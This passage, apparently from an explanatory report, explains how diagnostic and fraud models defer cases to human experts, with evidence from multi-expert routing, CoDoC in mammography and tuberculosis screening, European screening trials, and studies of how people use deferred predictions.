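With several experts, the rule is to subtract each expert's fee from that expert's chance of being right and give the case to the one with the highest result. The model counts as an expert with no fee. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, researchers extended both the softmax loss and the one-vs-all loss to several experts in 2023.

In the softmax version, each expert becomes an extra class, which makes close decisions harder to learn. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right and one expert has a 90% chance. A perfectly trained network gives "defer" 0.474 and the likeliest label 0.421, a difference of 0.053. With five experts at 90% each, the figures are 0.164 and 0.145, so an error of 0.02 could reverse the decision. One-vs-all estimates don't shrink as experts are added, because each expert's chance of being right is estimated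 separately. The 2026 paper *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* is about alternatives to the extra-class design.

Another option is to ask several experts and take a majority vote. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. At the bank's prices, including the cost of errors, one review costs $25 per payment and three cost $25.40, so the panel is slightly too expensive, though it would clearly be worth its fees if each error cost $1,000. Voting helps little when the reviewers all misjudge the same unusual payment.

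Joint training can cause problems when staff change. A classifier that has learned to leave one group of cases to a particular expert may be poor at them, and the bank can't fix that by adjusting the deferral rule after the expert resigns. The problem is worst with α at 0, the setting that produced the largest gain in the simulated test, because the classifier has then learned only from cases the expert got wrong. If the bank uses a finished classifier with a separate deferral rule, it only has to update its estimate of the expert's accuracy.

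Estimating a reviewer's accuracy still takes data. If a new reviewer gets 90 of 100 payments right, the 95% interval for the reviewer's accuracy is about 82% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether the reviewer beats a model that is right 85% of the time. The rule also requires the reviewer's accuracy on each kind of payment, so with five kinds, even this much precision would take 500 payments with known answers.

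The bank can start from the record of its other reviewers. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, and the bank treats the new reviewer as having already judged 20 payments and got 18 right. If the new reviewer then gets 7 of the first 10 right, their estimated accuracy is 25/30, or 83%. After 70 right out of 100, it is 88/120, or 73%. The calculation requires no retraining and gives the reviewer's own record more influence as it grows. It works poorly at first if the new reviewer is very unlike the others.

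Madras and colleagues suggest a similar use of pooled data. They cite research that found common patterns in how people decide, and infer that a system trained with some decision-makers could work with new ones. This is plausible for shared weaknesses, such as inexperience with a rare disease, but not for one person's specialty. Experts can also change while in the job, through practice, fatigue or working with the model. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies the case where the available experts vary while the system is learning.

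### When models outscore physicians

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a study, published in Science, in which an AI system diagnosed simulated cases far more accurately than physicians. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis after each answer, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). This gives the system a kind of fallback, because it can order a test before committing to a diagnosis.

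The main benchmark turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into such step-by-step encounters. According to the earlier preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a language model holds the case record and releases information on request to the human or AI making the diagnosis. The study also used more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results.

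| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Complex, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% |

If either MAI-DxO or one of these physicians must handle every case, the premise that the expert is likelier to be right fails on these cases. But the averages don't show which is likelier to be right on a particular case. The system missed 17% of the complex cases, and the physicians may have solved many of those or none. The next table gives the possible range per 100 cases and the result if the two err independently.

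| | Least overlap in what they solve | Independent errors | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: physician right, system wrong | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Emergency: physician right, system wrong | 20 | 9 | 0 |

If the physicians' errors were independent of the system's, a score that flagged every mistake and nothing else would let the physicians raise the total to about 89% on both sets. A realistic score might lower it. Suppose the 20 lowest-scoring cases in every 100 complex ones include 10 of the system's 17 errors, which would be a fairly good ranking. The system is right on the other 10. If physicians solve 36% of the 20 cases, as they do overall, they get about seven right, so deferring loses about three correct diagnoses. Deferring to a specialist who solved 70% of them would gain four.

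With a very accurate model, deferral therefore helps only if the trust score or the expert is better. The study compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, although a hospital would probably send its most puzzling cases to specialists. The simulation also removes an advantage that physicians have on a ward, where they can notice how a patient looks or moves. In the simulation, the physician and the system get their information from the same language model, so a physician can learn more only by asking better questions. When a model is close to the best possible, extra information of the kind available on a ward is the main remaining reason to defer.

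Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients interact with MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. With both assessments and a confirmed diagnosis for each patient, the researchers could count how often the physician is right when the system is wrong. If they also record the system's confidence, they could check whether a score would have identified those patients in advance.

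## Deferral in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis

Much of the evidence on the fourth premise, that the expert is more likely than the model to be right on the deferred cases, comes from screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Screening programmes already keep X-rays together with the radiologists' decisions and any later diagnoses, so researchers only have to run a model on the images.

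### How radiologists read screening images

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most organised programmes in Europe use two. If the two disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or arbitration usually settles the case, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. The programme then recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests, such as an ultrasound or a biopsy.

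Two measures describe how well this works:

sensitivity = women with cancer who are recalled / all women with cancer

specificity = women without cancer who are not recalled / all women without cancer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) used the records of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%, so it caught about 280 of the cancers and recalled about 990 women who didn't have cancer. The sensitivity looks low partly because the 414 include cancers that doctors found between screenings or at the next one, three years later.

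Because cancer is rare, a change of one percentage point in specificity in this group affects about 254 women without cancer, while the same change in sensitivity affects about four women with it.

### How CoDoC chooses which scores to defer

Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google, built a deferral system called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). They designed it for hospitals that buy a diagnostic model they can't change for regulatory or commercial reasons. CoDoC uses only the model's score, not the image. The score runs from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). CoDoC learns when to defer to a clinician from tuning cases that each have a score, a clinician's decision and a confirmed diagnosis. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred examples are typically enough.

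From the tuning cases, CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups:

- women with cancer whom the clinician recalled
- women with cancer whom the clinician missed
- healthy women whom the clinician cleared
- healthy women whom the clinician recalled

It then calculates the advantage of deferring at each score. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. At low scores the model would clear the woman, so deferring helps if she has a cancer that the clinician would find and does harm if she is healthy and the clinician would recall her:

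advantage = λ × share of all cancers that have this score and the clinician finds − (1 − λ) × share of all healthy women who have this score and the clinician recalls

At high scores the model would recall her, and deferring has the opposite effects:

advantage = (1 − λ) × share of all healthy women who have this score and the clinician clears − λ × share of all cancers that have this score and the clinician misses

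CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. In this invented example, the model recalls women with scores of 0.5 or more, and λ is 0.5.

| Score | Model alone would | Sensitivity if deferred | Specificity if deferred | Advantage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | clear | +0.8 points | −2.4 points | −0.80 | model clears |
| 0.3–0.4 | clear | +3.0 points | −0.4 points | +1.30 | defer |
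| 0.5–0.6 | recall | −1.8 points | +2.7 points | +0.45 | defer |
| 0.9–1 | recall | −4.0 points | +0.5 points | −1.75 | model recalls |

This applies the previous section's comparison between model and expert to each score separately, so it treats all women with the same score alike.

### Why CoDoC smooths the data

The range to defer usually lies in the middle, so an engineer could choose its lower and upper limits directly from results on validation data, without using the four distributions. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and argue that it is unreliable when there are few cancers.

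The tuning data for the UK rule contained 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers. A single cancer therefore changes the measured sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points, and only cases on which the model and the clinician disagree can affect the choice of limits. If no such cases have scores between 0.22 and 0.31, every lower limit in that range does equally well on the tuning data, but the choice among them will affect how new patients are handled. If one unusual cancer falls in that range instead, that case alone may determine the limit.

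CoDoC avoids this by using kernel density estimation, which spreads each case over nearby scores. A cancer with a score of 0.31 then also counts a little at 0.28. The smoothed advantage crosses zero at definite points, which become the limits. Too much smoothing would hide real differences, so Dvijotham and colleagues used a separate validation set to choose the amount. For the UK data, this set contained another 955 cancers.

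On the UK data, with 243 cancers, threshold search did almost exactly as well as CoDoC, so the danger there was small. Smoothing clearly helped only on a US data set with 26 cancers for tuning, where each cancer changes the sensitivity by almost four percentage points.

### Results on the UK records

CoDoC can defer to the first reader alone or to the usual two readers with arbitration. Dvijotham and colleagues tested two settings for each option, one meant to find more cancers and the other to reduce false alarms.

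| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC and first reader, more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC and first reader, fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC and two readers, more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% | about 0.7 |
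| CoDoC and two readers, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% | about 0.7 |

Deferring to the first reader helped, even though that reader was less sensitive and less specific than the model. With 0.15 readings per woman, specificity was 2.6 percentage points higher than with the model alone, and sensitivity was 0.5 points lower. This took about 3,900 readings and resulted in about 660 fewer false alarms and two more missed cancers. The fourth premise therefore held for these women, but it would have failed if the reader had decided every case.

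Only the last row is better than double reading on both measures. It corresponds to about three more cancers found and 200 fewer false alarms, with a third of the readings. Dvijotham and colleagues put the reduction in false alarms at 25%, but the specificities in their table imply about 20%.

Their other comparisons with double reading use a generous margin, counting a result as no worse if it is within five percentage points. In this group, that could mean 20 more missed cancers or over 1,200 more false alarms. For example, they describe the version with 0.15 readings per woman as more accurate than double reading, though it would have missed about 13 more cancers while raising about 100 fewer false alarms. The version with 0.34 readings would have found about 21 more cancers than double reading but raised about 1,100 more false alarms. Whether either version is an improvement depends on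 how a programme weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, a group in which the model raised significantly more false alarms than the reader. CoDoC had no information about age, so the difference came from the model's scores. Deferral recovered much of the specificity the model had lost in this group, but CoDoC didn't do better than the reader.

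### Results in US clinics

In a US test on 7,074 examinations from NYU Langone Health in New York, a model from a different developer had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, compared with 96.7% and 84.5% for a single radiologist's reading. CoDoC matched the radiologist's sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9% with about half the readings. A model that is less accurate than an expert can therefore still improve on the expert's results if it decides only the cases where its score is reliable. But the test set had only about 30 cancers, too few to estimate reliably how many such a system would miss.

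Another test used the model from the UK study at a US screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. Dvijotham and colleagues left the model unchanged and tuned only the deferral rule on local records. Of 174 cancers in the test set, the model alone found 84, the single reader 87 and CoDoC 99. CoDoC's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than the reader's (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), and its specificity was half a point lower. The readers could also look at tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray, which gave them information beyond the ordinary mammogram.

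### Two tuberculosis models that deferral could not improve

In tuberculosis screening, a chest X-ray helps determine who needs a laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues used the records of 23,954 people from three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who had all received both the X-ray and the test. They fitted CoDoC to half the records and tested it on the other half, using scores from five commercial models. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%, and all five models were more accurate.

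| Model | Alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

For the first three models, CoDoC significantly raised specificity with little loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read only about one in every three or four X-rays. For models 4 and 5, the gain in specificity came with a larger loss of sensitivity, and Dvijotham and colleagues did not count this as an improvement.

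They then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped. They let the rule defer cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted it directly to the test cases, whose answers a real system wouldn't have. This gives an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule based only on the score. For models 4 and 5, even this limit was very close to the accuracy of the model alone. The radiologists' decisions were better than the model's in hardly any range of scores, so the fourth premise failed.

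A rule that used the image as well as the score might still have found cases worth deferring, and so might a rule that deferred to more accurate readers. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work on CoDoC as purely theoretical and based on historical data. In all of these tests, the researchers used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the ordinary mix of images without the model. No radiologist read an image because CoDoC had deferred it, so the results don't test the fifth premise, that people decide deferred cases as well as their record suggests.

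### Letting the model decide only when it is confident

Leibig and colleagues had already simulated a similar division of work with German mammograms. Their model cleared women with very low scores, marked those with very high scores as suspicious and left the rest to a radiologist. They compared this combination with a single radiologist on 82,851 examinations from two screening sites not used in training.

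| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model when confident, otherwise radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Again, a model that was worse overall improved the combination. With these limits, it correctly cleared 63% of examinations. But the data contained no cancers that both original readers had missed, so all these sensitivities are percentages of the cancers that double reading found. The simulation also assumed that the model's confident decisions were final.

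The Dutch study that RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes added a separate measure of uncertainty. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues ran a model on 41,469 examinations from Utrecht. They used half to set the limits and half to test them. Of the eight measures they tried, by HealthDay's (2025) count, they chose the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p,

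entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 2% or 98%. When entropy was low, the model decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The model decided 38% of the examinations alone. The model and radiologists together found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AUROC for telling cancers from normal examinations was 0.96 when the model was confident and 0.87 when it wasn't. On the confident cases, the model's sensitivity was 85.4%, slightly below the two radiologists' 88.9%. Deferral in this study saved work without making screening more accurate. This study also simulated deferral on past readings. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score.

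Fixed limits also depend on scores meaning the same thing in use as they did in testing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography model at 12 UK sites, where its results did not affect patients' care. The cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

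### Routing by risk and routing by uncertainty

Some screening systems send mammograms to different readers according to the risk of cancer instead of the model's uncertainty. The two methods agree on low-risk cases and on doubtful ones, but differ when the model is almost certain that a woman has cancer. The table uses the Swedish trial described below to illustrate routing by risk and the Dutch study to illustrate routing by uncertainty. Its probabilities are invented.

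| Probability of cancer | Risk | Uncertainty | Routing by risk | Routing by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | low | low | one radiologist | model clears |
| 40% | high | high | two radiologists | two radiologists |
| 98% | high | low | two radiologists | model recalls |

The last row contains few women but many of those with cancer. In the Dutch study, cancer was slightly more common among the confident cases (9.8 per 1,000) than among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). A low-risk group, by contrast, should contain very few cancers. In earlier studies of the model used in Sweden, the tenth of examinations with the highest risk scores contained 87–90% of screen-detected cancers.

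A programme that routes by uncertainty leaves some positive decisions to the model as well as negative ones. Verboom estimated that the model alone would make about 19% of the recall decisions. She suggested that radiologists could review these too, since most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. This would add little work because the model recalls few women.

### When a person still reads every mammogram

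*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the largest study of routine use, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from 2021 to 2023. The software came from Vara, the company behind the model that Leibig and colleagues had tested, and it also acted on the lowest and highest scores. It tagged the 57% of examinations with the lowest scores as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged the mammogram normal.

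Two radiologists still read each examination, so the model made no decisions alone. In the group where at least one radiologist used the software, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, and 204 women were found to have cancer after a radiologist accepted an alert. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups.

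The adjustment matters because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to another program for the rest. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from correcting for those choices. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment, but none of these protects against bias as well as random assignment.

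MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, a model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for scores of 8 or more, could also see marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the model.

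*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers, which appear after a negative screening and before the next one, is a better test than the number detected. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the model reduced interval cancers, but it rules out an increase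 of 20% or more, the limit set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

This is the strongest evidence that a model's score can safely reduce the number of readings. But the trial tested whether a mammogram with a lower risk score needs a second reader, and a person made every decision. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks and scores, which may have helped the radiologists find more cancers.

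### Clearing women without a reader

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in Germany if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. In the group that used the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, about one in 7,700. Those 20 would have been missed if nobody had read the examinations. Cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed will appear only in later follow-up.

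The true number of missed cancers may also be higher because the radiologists could see the tag. In the other group, where they couldn't, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged as normal, or one in 4,300. The difference may be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of cases, but they may also have looked less carefully when they could see that an examination was tagged as normal.

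*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that tested this kind of automation on new patients. The images of 31,301 women went through both ordinary double reading and a parallel procedure in which the model cleared low-risk examinations without a reader and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure is deferral in the strict sense, although the model decides only the low-risk cases.

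The AI approach reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The gain must come from how radiologists read the mammograms they still read, with the model's support, since leaving the others unread can't find more cancers. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about seven more recalls for each additional cancer, and a larger increase than the trial was designed to rule out. With tomosynthesis, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same, and the workload fell by a similar amount.

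This trial compared the two procedures on the same women, and radiologists actually read the deferred cases with the model's help, so it is more informative about deferral than the replays. But each woman also had an ordinary double reading, so the trial didn't test what happens when a programme relies on the model alone to clear her.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence doesn't support replacing radiologists with an autonomous model. Models working alone had an average AUROC of about 0.89, but the review estimates that a model's AUROC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Radiologists would probably outperform a model near the bottom of that range on many more cases than one near the top, so a programme can't copy its deferral limits from another country.

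## How people handle the cases passed to them

The fifth premise of the case for deferral is that people decide the cases passed to them as well as their record suggests. The screening simulations couldn't test this because they reused decisions radiologists had already made.

### Why a good record can mislead

A reviewer may have an excellent record because most cases are easy. Suppose a bank's reviewer catches 80% of frauds and clears 98% of genuine payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, the reviewer is right on 97.8% of them. If the model defers a group in which 40% are fraudulent, the reviewer is right on only 90.8%, even if each kind of payment is no harder to judge than before. The deferred payments are probably harder to judge too, since the model tends to defer frauds that look genuine and genuine payments that look like fraud.

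Reviewers can also learn from the fact that the model deferred a case. Suppose a payment has a pattern that is four times as common among frauds as among genuine payments. Its chance of being fraudulent is about 4% in the ordinary mix of payments, but 73% among deferred ones. A reviewer who doesn't know that the model deferred the payment may therefore be far too lenient.

### The Serengeti experiment

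In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested how the message that accompanies a deferred case affects people's accuracy. People judged whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. In the others, the animal may be distant, camouflaged or partly out of the frame.

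The system deferred photographs whose scores fell in a middle range, about 1% of the total. On the data used to choose that range, individual volunteers labelled 96.1% of photographs correctly and the model 97.2%. According to the appendix to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, the model was right on 97.8% of the test photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that half contained animals and the model was right on exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The participants had practised on ten examples, including one the model got wrong, but they didn't know that the model had deferred all 80.

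| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Whether the model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The figures for the last two conditions are approximate because they are derived from averages; Bondi and colleagues don't report those conditions separately. Across all the photographs, the deferral message raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both effects were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, and they recommend collecting response times to learn more.

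The prediction did harm because wrong predictions changed more answers than right ones. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. On photographs that it got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People already agreed with most of the right predictions, so seeing them could improve fewer answers. Seeing the prediction also raised people's agreement with it by 11.6 points when their confidence was low, but by only 4.5 points when it was high.

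Whichever message participants saw, their accuracy was far below the volunteers' 96.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the volunteers were different people and sometimes labelled three consecutive frames together, which could reveal a moving animal. But the difficulty of the photographs probably explains much of the gap. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

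The model was right on half of the photographs in the experiment. Someone who planned on people being right on 96.1% of them would expect people to make 46 fewer errors per 100 photographs than the model, but even with the best message, people made only about 12 fewer.

### When the prediction might help

Whether showing the prediction helps depends on how often the model is right about the cases it defers. If that share is a, and people respond to right and wrong predictions as they did in the Serengeti experiment,

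change in accuracy = 5.1 × a − 8.7 × (1 − a)

in percentage points, compared with no message. The two effects cancel when a is 63%. At the experiment's 50%, the prediction costs 1.8 points. At the 57.7% found among all deferred photographs, it costs 0.7 points, and at 80% it would add 2.3.

This matters when a system defers because errors are expensive. The bank with a threshold of 91% may defer many payments on which its model is right 80% of the time, and its reviewers might benefit from seeing the prediction. But the formula is only a rough guide, because people may react differently to a model they know is more accurate. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other data or for experts. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test, the deferral message improved both experts' accuracy, but the messages interacted somewhat differently.

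### Showing the prediction with its uncertainty

An organisation can instead show every prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty and let people decide whether to follow the prediction. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested this with 445 people. Each person used census, credit or school records to classify 40 individuals, for example by whether a student would pass. One group worked alone, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty.

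Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy substantially, and seeing its uncertainty as well raised it slightly further (p = 0.049). In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no measurable difference whether the picture used a needle or dots, or whether it showed a single probability or a range.

In a study by Marusich and colleagues, only 2 of the 150 people who saw the model's prediction alone were more accurate than the model, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. Participants had the same information as the model, so they lacked the advantage an expert might have from examining a patient. The uncertainty estimates were also unusually trustworthy, because the researchers had checked them against the true answers. They concede that their method would be reckless without those answers, which an organisation doesn't have for new cases.

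How people use a model's uncertainty matters as much as whether they see it. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people matched their reliance to the model's confidence better when they saw that confidence as a calibrated frequency, such as "right on 70 of 100 similar cases". But they still followed wrong predictions too often, and displaying uncertainty did not reduce this over-reliance.

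Showing people a model's prediction may help least on the cases that a system would defer. In *Why not both?* (2025), 112 people judged whether someone earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with a model's help. There were four versions of the help, ranging from a prediction alone to a prediction with probabilities and explanations. In three of them, accuracy rose significantly when the person was unsure and the model's confidence was at least 80%. When the model's confidence was below 65%, only one version produced a significant gain, and only for people who were unsure. A deferral system usually handles high-confidence cases automatically, so its reviewers would rarely see the predictions that helped most.

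A more detailed display can help people recognise good predictions without protecting them from bad ones. In an experiment on stroke rehabilitation, 27 therapists, other health workers and students rated patients' arm movements from videos. They used one display that showed the model's class probability as a number, and another that mapped how close the patient was to the centre of each class and to similar past patients, whose images they could open.

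Participants gave the right rating 74% of the time with the map and 66% with the number. About half of that difference existed before they saw the model's output, when they were right 71% and 67% of the time. Accuracy rose about three points with the map and fell about one with the number. With the map, people rejected fewer right predictions (12% of all ratings, compared with 21%) but accepted wrong ones about as often. The nine experienced therapists became slightly less accurate with either display. The experiment can't separate the effect of the distances from that of the examples.

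### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

A reviewer might want to know whether the model is unsure because the case is ambiguous or because it has seen few cases like it. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether this affects how much people rely on a model's advice. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw a model's price range and could then revise their estimate. The measure of reliance was

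weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (middle of the model's range − first estimate)

Someone who moves from $300,000 to $350,000 after seeing a range centred on $400,000 has a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 40 people learned that the uncertainty came from variation in prices, and another 40 learned that it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. Both groups relied less on wider ranges, with no significant difference between them. In the second experiment, also with 80 people, one group saw only the range, and the other also saw separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty. The average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and this difference was not significant either.

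In an exploratory analysis, Holstein and colleagues found that people who saw separate ratings for two kinds of uncertainty rejected highly uncertain advice more often. When both ratings were "very high", the typical participant ignored the advice completely. The study measured reliance, so it doesn't show whether these rejections made participants' estimates more accurate. Separate ratings would also have to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty to be useful, and many standard methods give nearly interchangeable estimates of them.

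Clinicians say they want different information when a case is ambiguous than when the system lacks knowledge. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, 71.0% of clinicians wanted a summary of the competing options for an ambiguous case, and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When the system lacked knowledge, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted it to abstain. However, information that people might reasonably ask for can make them less accurate, as it did for the Serengeti participants.

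### How radiologists weigh a model's advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the information that professional radiologists received. Adding AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but adding contextual information did.

The study attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions and their own information as independent. An invented example shows what each mistake does. Suppose a disease is as likely as not beforehand, and a radiologist and a model judge it from separate evidence. The correct way to combine their judgments is

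combined odds = radiologist's odds × model's odds

If the radiologist's own evidence gives a 30% chance of disease and the model's gives 95%, the odds are 3/7 and 19. Multiplying them gives combined odds of about 8, or a probability of 89%. A radiologist who gives the model only half its proper weight multiplies 3/7 by the square root of 19 instead and arrives at 65%.

If the radiologist and the model both put the chance at 80% because of the same shadow on the X-ray, the model's estimate adds almost nothing, and the chance is still about 80%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as separate evidence multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or about 94%. Radiologists can therefore be too confident when the two estimates agree, as well as too slow to follow the model when they differ.

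Because of these mistakes, dividing cases between radiologists and a model can work better than having them judge each case together.

| Group | Model alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist who sees the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 90% right | 85% right | 87% right |
| Cases where patient history matters | 80% right | 92% right | 91% right |

If radiologists judge every case with the model's help, they are right 89% of the time. If the model decides one group of cases and radiologists decide the other without help, 91% of the decisions are right, and radiologists read half as many cases. Correctly combining the model's judgment with the radiologist's could be more accurate than either arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless mistakes in combining the judgments can be corrected, the best design gives cases to a radiologist or to the model, but rarely to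 a radiologist with the model's help.

Results from breast cancer screening in Sweden and Germany are more favourable to assistance. The models there gave radiologists help beyond a probability, such as marking suspicious areas or prompting a second look, which may be easier to use correctly. A programme should therefore test the kind of help it plans to offer.

### Designing the split

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used an online fact-checking experiment to study how to divide cases. Their method predicts a policy's accuracy from experimental results, without a detailed theory of how people make decisions. Its predictions were also accurate for policies outside the data they used to develop it. The pre-analysis plan for the second round called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under each set of information.

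People again gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the claims the AI was confident about and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's predictions. But showing people the predictions added negligible benefit beyond that automation.

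This recommendation seems to contradict the Serengeti result, in which predictions did harm. But the experiments used different tasks, and the Serengeti researchers deliberately chose photographs on which the model was right only half the time. If the fact-checking model was right more often on its uncertain claims, its predictions would have been less likely to mislead reviewers. In both experiments, though, reviewers of deferred cases gained little or nothing from seeing the prediction.

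### Over-reliance, fading attention and loss of skill

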